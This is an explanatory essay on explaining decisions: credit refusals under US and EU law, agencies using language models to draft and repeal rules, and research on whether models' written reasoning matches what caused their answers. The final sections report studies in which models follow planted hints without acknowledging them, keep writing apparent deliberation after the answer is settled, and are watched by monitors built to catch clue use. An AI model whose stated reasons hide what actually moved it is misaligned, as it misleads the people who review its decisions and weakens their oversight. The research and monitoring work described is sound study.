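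Machine-learning models make this harder because a lender may not know which of hundreds of variables caused a refusal. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the Act for many lenders, stated in a circular that lenders using complex algorithms still had to meet the notice requirements, according to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on its sample form if it was not the real one.

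Neither circular is in force. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the Bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the 2023 circular in the same batch. The circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, so the duty to give reasons remains. A lender still can't refuse to give an applicant reasons because its model is too complicated to explain. But it has less official guidance on what counts as an accurate reason, and it may be less afraid that the Bureau will check.

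### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice explained what this means in a dispute over a mobile phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that an operator refused the contract to an Austrian customer, known as CK, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. CK was puzzled because the score the company disclosed was good.

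Dun & Bradstreet resisted explaining further, saying that its methods were trade secrets. In February 2025 the court ruled that CK was entitled to know "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the data (quoted in datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). Handing over an algorithm or a complex formula is not enough, because most people could not use it to understand or challenge the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer should see.

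SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that the court suggested it may be appropriate to explain a result by telling people how far different personal data would have changed it. On CK's good score, Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that if the profile Dun & Bradstreet disclosed differed from the one it had used, it had to explain the one it had used. A plausible justification is therefore not enough, since a company could easily write one for a profile it had never used.

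The right covers only decisions that a company makes by purely automated means, although the court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. People also have to ask for the explanation. CK's case took years, over a contract worth 120 euros a year, and few customers would go to that trouble.

### What Article 86 adds, and when

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that involve both a person and an AI system. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision". Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk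 AI system rules* notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud.

The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it should matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision and the GDPR right is in doubt. It also puts the duty on the lender, whereas CK had to pursue the company that produced the score.

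It is unclear when this right begins. Most of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, moved the obligations for credit scoring and similar uses to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the delayed requirements as those in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the rule that defines a high-risk system is in the delayed part, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027 and that nobody can use the right until then.

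That argument seems plausible, and applicants would be unwise to count on Article 86 before then. Some may have to wait longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk requirements unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. If this exemption extends to Article 86, a lender could avoid the duty by keeping its old model.

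### One refused loan

Suppose a lender gives applicants 2 points for every $1,000 of yearly income and 2 points for each year at their current address, with up to 10 points for address. It subtracts 15 points for each payment they have missed in the past two years. Anyone with at least 60 points gets a loan. One applicant earns $30,000, has lived in the same place for five years and has never missed a payment, but a credit agency has mixed up her file with a stranger's and recorded two missed payments.

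| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 64 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −9 |
| Time at address | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 63 |

The lender refuses her. With the right file she would have had 70 points and passed.

An American lender would have to give her a list of factors. Regulation B's commentary lets the lender choose them by comparing her points with those of people who narrowly passed. She falls 21 points short on missed payments and 4 short on income, so the notice should list missed payments first. If the lender states this plainly, she will know at once that something is wrong. If it uses a vaguer phrase such as "credit history", she may assume that her history is too short. The Fair Credit Reporting Act helps here because it requires the lender to name the credit agency and lets her get a free copy of her file and dispute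 it.

The lender might instead give her a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result. It could truthfully write, "With an income of 40,000 you would have been approved." That income would have given her 80 points for income and a total of exactly 60. The statement is clear and gives her something to aim for, but it hides the mistake. She might spend years trying to earn another 10,000 when all she needed was a corrected file. "With no missed payments you would have been approved" is equally true and would have revealed the error. A counterfactual exposes a mistake only if it mentions the incorrect item, and the lender usually chooses which item to mention.

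An account of the procedure is the most reliable of the three, provided it includes her own data. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, the lender or scoring company would have to explain which data it used and how. It could say that it found two missed payments in the agency's file and took off 15 points for each. She could then spot the false record, and would also notice if the lender had recorded her income or added up her points incorrectly. A general statement that the lender considers income, payment history and time at address would not help her find any of these errors.

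If a loan officer had refused her after seeing the score, Article 86 should entitle her to an explanation of how the score influenced the decision, including that missed payments were a main element. That would probably be enough to make her suspect a mistake. But the article does not expressly require the lender to list the data it used, so she might still need a copy of her file to find the mistake.

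All this is easier with three factors than with a model that combines hundreds. With hundreds, the lender would have to estimate how much each one contributed, and different methods of estimating can produce different lists of reasons for the same refusal. Whether a language model can reliably report its own reasons is a separate problem.

Even with a perfect account of the procedure, the applicant could not tell whether 15 points is a sensible penalty for a missed payment, because she sees only her own refusal. Checking that would require comparing how thousands of borrowers repaid their loans, which the lender or a regulator could do.

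## When officials have AI write their reasons

An official can save time by reusing a standard paragraph, but anyone who compares a few of her refusals can see that she did. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a different explanation for each decision almost as quickly. They can also draft the long preamble in which an agency defends a national rule.

### What agencies have done so far

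In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of Gemini, Google's language model. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, ProPublica reported the following month. An employee remembered him calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad". At a later meeting, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said that a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes. According to notes of the meeting, he wanted rules that were "good enough", not even very good ones.

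The remark about word salad is a cruder version of McGarity's complaint about defensive drafting. But an official who considers the preamble filler is unlikely to change her mind while producing it.

Another tool, SweetREX, recommends which rules to repeal. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, presented it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, repeal was "the default case" under the instructions, and staff who disagreed were asked to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet. An agency normally has to justify repealing a rule, but here the employee who wanted to keep the rule had to give written reasons. Members of the immigration appeals board had moved towards the outcome that needed no written reasons, and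 busy housing officials might well do the same.

DOGE estimated that SweetREX would cut the time needed to review more than 100,000 public comments from about 36 hours to 2.4. Even 36 hours would allow only about a second per comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that this work often took weeks.

It is unclear how much anyone has used the SweetREX tool. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, says DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations, and reportedly to write all the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But a person familiar with the HUD documents told FedScoop they don't show whether the department wrote or repealed any rule based on the tool's recommendations.

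Agencies are more open about using AI to sort comments. Lee's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal. The EPA's published inventory lists 82 uses of AI, many for routine jobs such as scheduling. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) calls the agency's adoption of AI "much more aspirational than real".

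Outsiders can't easily tell whether any rule written this way has taken effect. ProPublica learned that the Transportation Department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, but the department had not published the rule by January 2026. A federal law requires agencies to keep public inventories of their AI uses, yet HUD's does not list SweetREX. According to *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a student advocacy group sued the Department of Education in October 2025 to make it disclose how it uses AI in rulemaking. The group believes the department used AI to review and answer comments.

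The closest court ruling concerns grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. In 2025 two DOGE employees pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create "an inclusive and impactful experience". The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026 a federal court held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection (Ascher 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*). The government argued that ChatGPT's answers were only context. The court replied that the classifications were the government's own, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers.

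### A baggage rule written by Claude

Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulation*, tested whether a model could draft a final rule. The Department of Transportation had proposed in 2021 that airlines refund baggage fees when bags arrive late. The department received about 29 comments, including 14 from airlines and four from consumer groups. Raso gave the proposal and all the substantive comments to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared its draft with the rule the department had issued. He then repeated the exercise with comments from only two airline associations and two consumer organisations or coalitions.

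| | Department's rule | Claude, all comments | Claude, four comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund due after, domestic | 12 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| Refund due after, international | 15 or 30 hours, depending on flight length | 30 hours | 15 hours |
| Clock starts | When the passenger can leave the plane | When the passenger reports the bag missing | When the passenger can leave the plane |
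| Clock can stop when the bag is merely ready for collection at the airport | No | Yes | No |

The draft based on all the comments looked like a federal rule but explained very little. It justified the longer deadlines by mentioning airlines' "operational challenges", without weighing the evidence for them. The department had answered a similar argument about infrequent flights by saying that airlines could hire couriers. Claude's draft also contradicted itself. Its definition of a late bag counted the 18 hours from the flight's arrival, but a later section counted them from the passenger's report. A passenger who reported a missing bag three hours after landing could not tell whether her refund was due 18 or 21 hours after landing.

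Such a mistake is easy to fix before the rule is published. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* warns that after publication, a court might reject the whole rule because of the mistake.

Raso was more worried that the draft had favored the airlines, apparently because they had sent the most comments. An agency is supposed to respond to the strength of an argument, however many people make it. His second draft, produced with most of the comments removed, supports this suspicion, but removing them also removed whatever evidence they contained. The same model can also give different answers to the same request, so one draft of each kind is weak evidence. A more generous deadline for airlines was also a policy choice that a different administration might have made deliberately.

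Raso expected later models to do better, and his results are a poor guide to current ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and its software let him upload only five files at a time. Newer models can read much more text and work on a task for far longer, so they have probably improved most on the thin explanations. It is harder to guess whether they still favour the more numerous side. A longer, more fluent draft could make that bias harder to notice, because it would give better arguments for whatever position the model came to favour.

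### Must a person do the thinking?

Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an agency may not simply approve what a model writes, even if the text is good. They say the Administrative Procedure Act can plausibly be read to require substantial human participation. An agency that relies on a mathematical model must explain the model's assumptions and defend its methods. By analogy, an agency that relies on a language model should explain how it chose the model, what it asked for and how it checked the answers.

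Ascher and Lewis also rely on the Act's wording. An agency may issue a rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", which suggests that somebody has to consider it. The D.C. Circuit has said that an agency may breach this duty if it depends on "severely skewed" staff summaries of the comments. DOGE suggested allowing an employee 12 minutes to review an AI-written proposal, and Ascher and Lewis doubt that this meets the duty.

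On the opposing view, a court should judge only the published text and the record. Cabinet secretaries have always signed explanations that their staff wrote, and under *Morgan* a challenger normally can't ask how closely a secretary read them. If agency reasons are justifications rather than motives, as Seidenfeld says, it should not matter who or what wrote them.

Coglianese, in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, partly supports this position. He thinks using a validated AI tool is almost certainly not inherently unlawful, even to help make policy, and that refusing to use one that had proved better than people could itself be arbitrary. But he would not let the EPA rely on a chatbot's opinion. When he asked ChatGPT about the national limit on ozone, it recommended cutting the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60 and gave plausible reasons. The EPA would still have to study the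 health effects and compare alternatives. The agency also couldn't point to the model's record of success, because it sets basically one national standard for each pollutant.

Suppose a transportation official decides to repeal a rule requiring trucks to have guards that stop cars from sliding underneath, because a trucking executive asked her to. She gives an AI model all the studies and public comments and tells it to defend the repeal and rebut every objection. It writes 200 flawless pages, answering each comment, discussing cheaper guards and noting where the evidence is uncertain. She skims them for 12 minutes and signs.

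A court that looked only at the text and record would uphold the repeal. The explanation covers the important issues and fits the evidence, and the agency published it with its decision, so it satisfies both *State Farm* and *Chenery*. Ascher and Lewis would call the repeal unlawful because nobody at the agency had considered the comments, and would compare the official's reasons to the contrived ones in the census case.

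The official would probably win today, mainly because her opponents would not find out what she had done. They would need strong evidence of bad faith before they could question her, and the agency would no doubt argue that her instructions to the model were internal drafts. The humanities grants case was unusual because DOGE's question to ChatGPT became known. The ruling in that case may even help her. If adopting a model's bad reasons makes them the government's own, she can argue that adopting good ones does too. However, the ruling did not address how much thought an agency must give to comments.

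The requirement to defend the model makes the most sense where the explanation relies on it for facts. If the preamble says that no study found the guards effective, a court needs to know how the model searched. But a judge can follow an argument about whether the guards are worth their price, and look for flaws in it, without knowing who wrote it.

The duty to consider comments is a harder case. If a staff lawyer had read every comment and written the same 200 pages, the agency could truthfully say that someone had considered them, even though the official's mind was just as closed. But the lawyer might have objected. Aida notes in *Ticking the Boxes* that an employee told to rebut a comment may develop qualms while drafting, and that a model is much less likely to resist. An official who uses a language model may never meet a refusal like the two that Ross's aide met over the census question.

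An agency could set up its model to object to bad arguments. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher reports that one version of Claude, when told to be candid, generally declined to make legal arguments that were objectively wrong. But most bad policies have at least a respectable argument for them, and the official who wants such a policy may also decide how candid the model should be.

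Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, would have courts look more closely at AI use when Congress has left the agency many value judgments, when the model drafts the substance of a rule, and when rights or safety are at stake. All three conditions would apply to the truck guards. But a court can't adjust its scrutiny unless it knows that the agency used AI. Aida therefore proposes that agencies disclose their use of AI and perhaps the instructions they gave it. They would have to disclose every attempt, since an official could otherwise ask several times, keep the draft she liked and publish it with a neutral request.

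### What happened to cover letters

Courts may need to read agencies' explanations differently now that AI can write them, even when a court never learns how a particular explanation was written. Stephenson's signalling theory depends on good explanations taking effort to produce, and economists have begun to measure what happens when other kinds of writing no longer take that effort.

Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They measured how closely each application was tailored to the job. Before language models became available, employers would pay considerably more for a worker who had written a tailored application, but afterwards they would not. Galdin and Silbert then used a statistical model of the market to estimate what would happen if applications lost all their value as signals.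 In the model, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before language models, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

The change in what employers would pay comes from actual bids, but the hiring figures come from a simulation of an extreme case. Both results are consistent with Stephenson's theory.

Answering each comment on a proposed rule is a bit like tailoring an application. Judges who treat detailed answers as a sign of care should be more cautious now that AI can write them. Aida describes an imaginary HUD rule for which the agency's individual replies make it look unusually attentive, though perhaps nobody there read even the best comments in full.

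The effect should be weaker in court than in hiring. An employer skims many applications and has little way to check them, whereas an agency's opponents can spend months looking for errors in its preamble and show them to the judge. A model's fluent prose is unlikely to hide a missing study from them. New experiments and surveys also still take money and time, so an agency that carries them out shows some commitment to the rule.

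Judges may adjust more slowly than employers on a busy website, who see many applications and soon find out how the workers perform. A judge sees only a few long rules each year and seldom learns how they turned out, so she may keep trusting polished writing for some time after it has stopped being a reliable sign of careful work.

### What agencies do with the time they save

AI could still help agencies write their reasons. OSHA might have replaced more of its outdated chemical limits if each explanation had taken less work. Raso found that Claude's summaries of the comments generally captured the main points, and thought they could save staff time and help them avoid overlooking objections. Ascher suggests that staff could also ask a model to criticize a draft before the public does. A lead office like the one that ignored its colleagues over corn mills could then learn of a serious objection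 before a lawsuit, although it could still ignore the objection.

Suppose a rule takes staff 1,000 hours, 700 writing and 300 thinking about objections. A model cuts the writing to 100 hours. The agency could then spend 900 hours on objections to that one rule, or it could issue two and a half times as many rules and spend the same 300 hours on objections to each. It could instead cut its staff by 60%.

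The Transportation Department seems unlikely to spend the time on objections. Zerzan said the department was "flooding the zone", and it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

Checking also uses up some of the time AI saves. Ascher says agencies should not use a model for a task if verifying the result takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check a claim that a rule is consistent with one case, but not a claim that it is consistent with every relevant case. It is hard to say whether summarising comments passes this test, because the only sure way to know that a summary left nothing out is to read the comments. Ascher suggests testing a model on old rules whose comments staff have already analysed. Skerry, whose organisation, Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, thinks that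 properly checking an AI-built record would probably take longer than having experts build it.

Reviewers can use the same tools. A judge's clerk could ask a model to list every substantial objection in the comments and find the agency's answer to each, then check the apparent gaps herself. Checking with a model might also have revealed that Claude's baggage rule started its clock at two different times. These checks would help courts find omissions and contradictions, but would not help with the truck guards, where the explanation has no gaps.

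Opponents of a rule can also use AI to write their arguments. Skerry cites a case in which Southern California's regional air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. If each comment makes a slightly different argument, an agency may need a model just to find the objections it must answer.

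## Do an AI model's stated reasons match what moved it?

When an organisation lets a model make a decision, rather than just write up an official's decision, the model's explanation may be the only statement of reasons. Researchers call such an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what caused the output. They can test faithfulness far more thoroughly in a model than in an official, because they can give a model the same case thousands of times and change one detail.

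Many users already assume that models' explanations are faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using models' written reasoning (244 of 1,000) treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

### Reasoning before the answer and explanations afterwards

Language models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose each token, the model runs all the text so far through its layers of computation once, a process called a forward pass. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the chain can help produce the answer, just as working on paper helps someone multiply large numbers.

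An explanation that a user requests after a model answers can't have helped produce that answer. It resembles the late reasons that courts ignore under the *Chenery* rule. A chain of thought comes before the answer, but the reasons in it can also be constructed. A model can do simple things, such as adding 7 and 8 or recognizing a name, within a forward pass and never write them down. It may also have settled on an answer before it writes the first word of its reasoning.

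### The hint experiment

The usual test for unwritten causes works as follows:

1. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say C.
2. She asks the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. She keeps the case only if the model switches to A.
4. She checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

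The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 200 of 1,000 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200, the rate is 25%. The hint is the only thing the researcher changed, so a switch is good evidence that the hint caused it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer always came first. Models then tended to pick the first option, but their reasoning gave other grounds for the choice, much as the shoppers had praised the quality of the stockings on the right. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result ruled out the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

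Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, the figure was 39%. Anthropic reported that reasoning that left out a hint the model had used was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, which suggests that the hints were not left out to save space.

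Both of those models are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run them. He gave each model 498 questions, without a hint and with six kinds of hint. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted its faithfulness better than its size did.

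The kind of hint mattered too. The models acknowledged 79% of the hints that offered improperly obtained information, but 54% of those that cited someone's opinion and 36% of those that appealed to consistency. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So a model that acknowledges one influence may not report others.

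Young found a much larger gap between the reasoning and the final answer. Keywords acknowledging the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the answer text in about 28.6%. He suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. The figures may not support that, since answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. But many users see only the answer, so they would usually not have learned about the hint.

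### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Young then tested how much these results depended on the marking method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), he applied each of three automatic methods to the 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same patterns and passed the cases they missed to a panel of three language models. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer or only mentioned it.

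The overall faithfulness rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. Some models' scores changed much more than that:

| Model | Word patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |

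Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when the panel did the marking and seventh when Claude did. The model Claude marked highest did well whoever marked it, and the one Claude marked lowest did badly, so the difference between those two is probably real. We can conclude very little from the order of the models in between.

The panel and Claude disagreed most about hints that cited someone's opinion. In 883 cases the panel accepted the reasoning and Claude did not, and the reverse happened only twice. Suppose a model writes, "The professor suggests A. Let me work it out," then gives a weak argument for A. It has mentioned the professor but presented the answer as its own work. An official does the same if she records that an executive asked for a repeal, gives unrelated grounds for granting it, and leaves the reader to assume the request made no difference. Claude's stricter question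 is therefore closer to what a principal wants to know, although Claude could only guess from the text whether the hint had mattered.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 75% or 95% in Young's, depending on the judge. Chen and colleagues also used different prompts and an earlier version of the model, so scoring can't explain the whole difference. But the higher figures in Young's study don't prove that models became more honest.

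*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that leaving out a hint is not the same as being unfaithful, because no written account could include everything in a model's computation. That is a good reason not to treat every omission as a lie. But the experiment keeps only the cases where the hint changed the answer, and an account that omits the deciding factor is a poor one, even if a complete account would be hard to give.

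The objection is stronger when the hint didn't change the model's answer. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept the correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67% to 76% of cases, and many of them never mentioned the hint. Leaving it out doesn't misrepresent the decision. But a supervisor might still want to know that someone had planted the hint, so a chain of thought can be faithful and yet hard to use for monitoring.

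### Asking the model afterwards

If a model's reasoning leaves out an influence, one could ask the model about it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models this way in December 2025. Their reasoning mentioned a hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials, but when then asked whether they had noticed any hints, the models answered yes 99.4% of the time.

The 20.7% is not comparable with Young's rates because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. A model that ignores a wrong hint and answers correctly has little reason to discuss it. The 99.4% also needs caution, because Mehta's follow-up question strongly implied that there had been a hint, and the hint was still in the prompt. A model can find and report a sentence in its prompt without knowing what influenced its earlier answer.

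Mehta also tried changing the instructions. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Ordering them to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100%, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none, and their answers became less accurate and more likely to follow the hints. Both percentages may be too high because Mehta identified reports by searching for words such as "hint". A reply like "I checked for hints and found none" could have counted as a report.

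### Editing the reasoning

The hint experiment tests for causes that the reasoning leaves out. A model can also state reasons that don't affect its answer, and researchers test for this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answers varied a great deal between tasks.

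In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. Deleting a sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini about 88% of the time, both in judging whether film reviews were positive and in solving school mathematics problems. It changed GPT-5.4's verdict on a review 0.1% of the time. They call reasoning like GPT-5.4's decorative.

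A third pattern shows why this label can mislead. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems when it had to answer at once and 96% when it could reason first, yet deleting any single sentence of the reasoning changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The model needed the reasoning as a whole but rarely depended on any one sentence. Good arguments are often like this, since a writer who makes the same point twice can cut either sentence without losing the point.

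The test can also miss steps that the model needed. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen models partway through their reasoning on mathematics problems and made them answer. They were right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the complete chain, so they needed the steps. But when the same models received a finished chain, they tended to copy the answer written in it. An experimenter who edits an early step but leaves the written answer in place could therefore wrongly conclude that the model hadn't needed that step to reach its answer.

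Basu and Chakraborty also told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but deleting a step changed the answer only slightly more often, 15.4% of the time compared with 14.1% before. The demand for fuller justification mostly produced more text, as critics of hard-look review say happens at agencies. The test used one model judging 100 film reviews, where a single word is often enough to decide the answer, so a harder task might have given a different result.

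Reasoning that affects the answer isn't necessarily good reasoning. The models whose reasoning steps most affected their answers in this study were also more easily swayed by what a user seemed to want to hear.

### Which sentences matter

Someone who reviews a decision usually wants to know which of the stated reasons carried it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader can tell. They measured the importance of a step by stopping the model just before it and just after it, letting the model continue 50 times from each point, and counting how often it reached its original answer:

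importance of a step = chance of the same answer after the step − chance before it

In one chain of thought, the model wrote two sentences that look equally important but had different effects on the chance of reaching its final answer. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again, which had no effect. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

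Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the steps that mattered. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the data allowed. A judge trained for this task did fairly well on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer and poorly on reasoning that ended in a right one. Most of these tests used small models working on mathematics. If the finding carries over to other decisions, reviewers will find it hardest to tell which reasons mattered in decisions that turned out right.

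### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity instead of its text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program called a probe to predict a model's final answer from that activity while the model was still reasoning. They compared the probe with another language model, the monitor, which read only the text and reported when the text indicated an answer. If the probe could identify the answer long before the monitor could, the model was producing text that looked like deliberation after its answer was in effect settled.

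This happened often on easy questions. Boppana and colleagues calculated how much faster one reader's accuracy rose than the other's as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means the text revealed the answer about as quickly as the model reached it. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on a broad exam that mostly tests recall and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, the values were 0.435 and 0.227, so this also happened to some extent on hard questions.

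Even on easy questions, some of the reasoning was genuine. Models rarely wrote that they were reconsidering or had suddenly realised something unless the probe found a large shift in the expected answer elsewhere in the same response. A monitor could therefore take expressions of doubt fairly seriously, and should be more careful with a smooth argument for an easy conclusion.

Reasoning of this kind can still be correct. A doctor who recognises a common illness at once can give sound textbook grounds for the diagnosis afterwards. But her account can't show that she would have changed her mind if the grounds had pointed the other way.

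*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether a model's reasoning draws on the same internal features as its immediate answer. The researchers used a tool that breaks a model's activity into features, each standing roughly for a concept. They found the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Then they removed those features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

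Removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of random ones, which suggests that the reasoning was connected to what produced the direct answer. But the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap were only about 8% more likely than cases in general to show an above-median effect, so finding the same concepts in both places is weak evidence that they drove the answer. Some of the concepts that mattered never appeared in the written reasoning.

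The test covered five fairly small models, and only questions on which the direct answer and the reasoned answer agreed. It also doesn't show whether any particular sentence is true. A model could use all the same concepts in its reasoning and still leave the decisive one out of the text.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The best evidence in favour of reading a model's reasoning comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer. Others were hard to use, such as a code comment that gave the answer as the length of a phrase plus 4,002. A model can use the first kind in a single forward pass, but has to work through the second kind in writing.

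METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model might have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three may have been mislabelled. Several later results are consistent with this, including those of Boppana and colleagues on hard questions. Dhoot also tested 11 models from six families and found that they often followed simple hints without saying so, but hardly ever did this with hints that required computation.

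METR used a more relaxed standard than Chen and colleagues. In METR's invented example, a model claims to have seen some numbers in a dream, then works through exactly the sum that the clue contains. Under the stricter standard, this is unfaithful because the model lied about its source. METR accepts it because a reader can see how the model got its answer. That is good enough for someone trying to catch a model using a clue, but it would not satisfy a court that objects to pretext.

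Even when a model's reasoning was unfaithful, another model could usually tell from it that the first had used a clue. METR's detector caught 99.3% of such runs and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. If 100 of 100,000 decisions had an improper cause, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 3,800 good decisions, and someone would have to check every flagged decision.

The detector did almost as well with simple clues, but the design of the experiment probably helped. When a model gives the right answer to a problem it can't solve, there is an obvious gap in its working. A loan file usually contains legitimate grounds for either decision, so a refusal prompted by the applicant's surname may leave no such gap. The model can also respond to a surname without any written reasoning. METR's finding is therefore reassuring about elaborate misconduct, such as planning sabotage,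 but much less reassuring about ordinary bias, which is a large part of what duties to give reasons are meant to expose.

METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and a Qwen model, all from 2025. It had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. Anthropic had run into the same problem with Claude Opus 4. If models use fewer clues, that is good news about their conduct, but researchers then have fewer cases in which to check their honesty.

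### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

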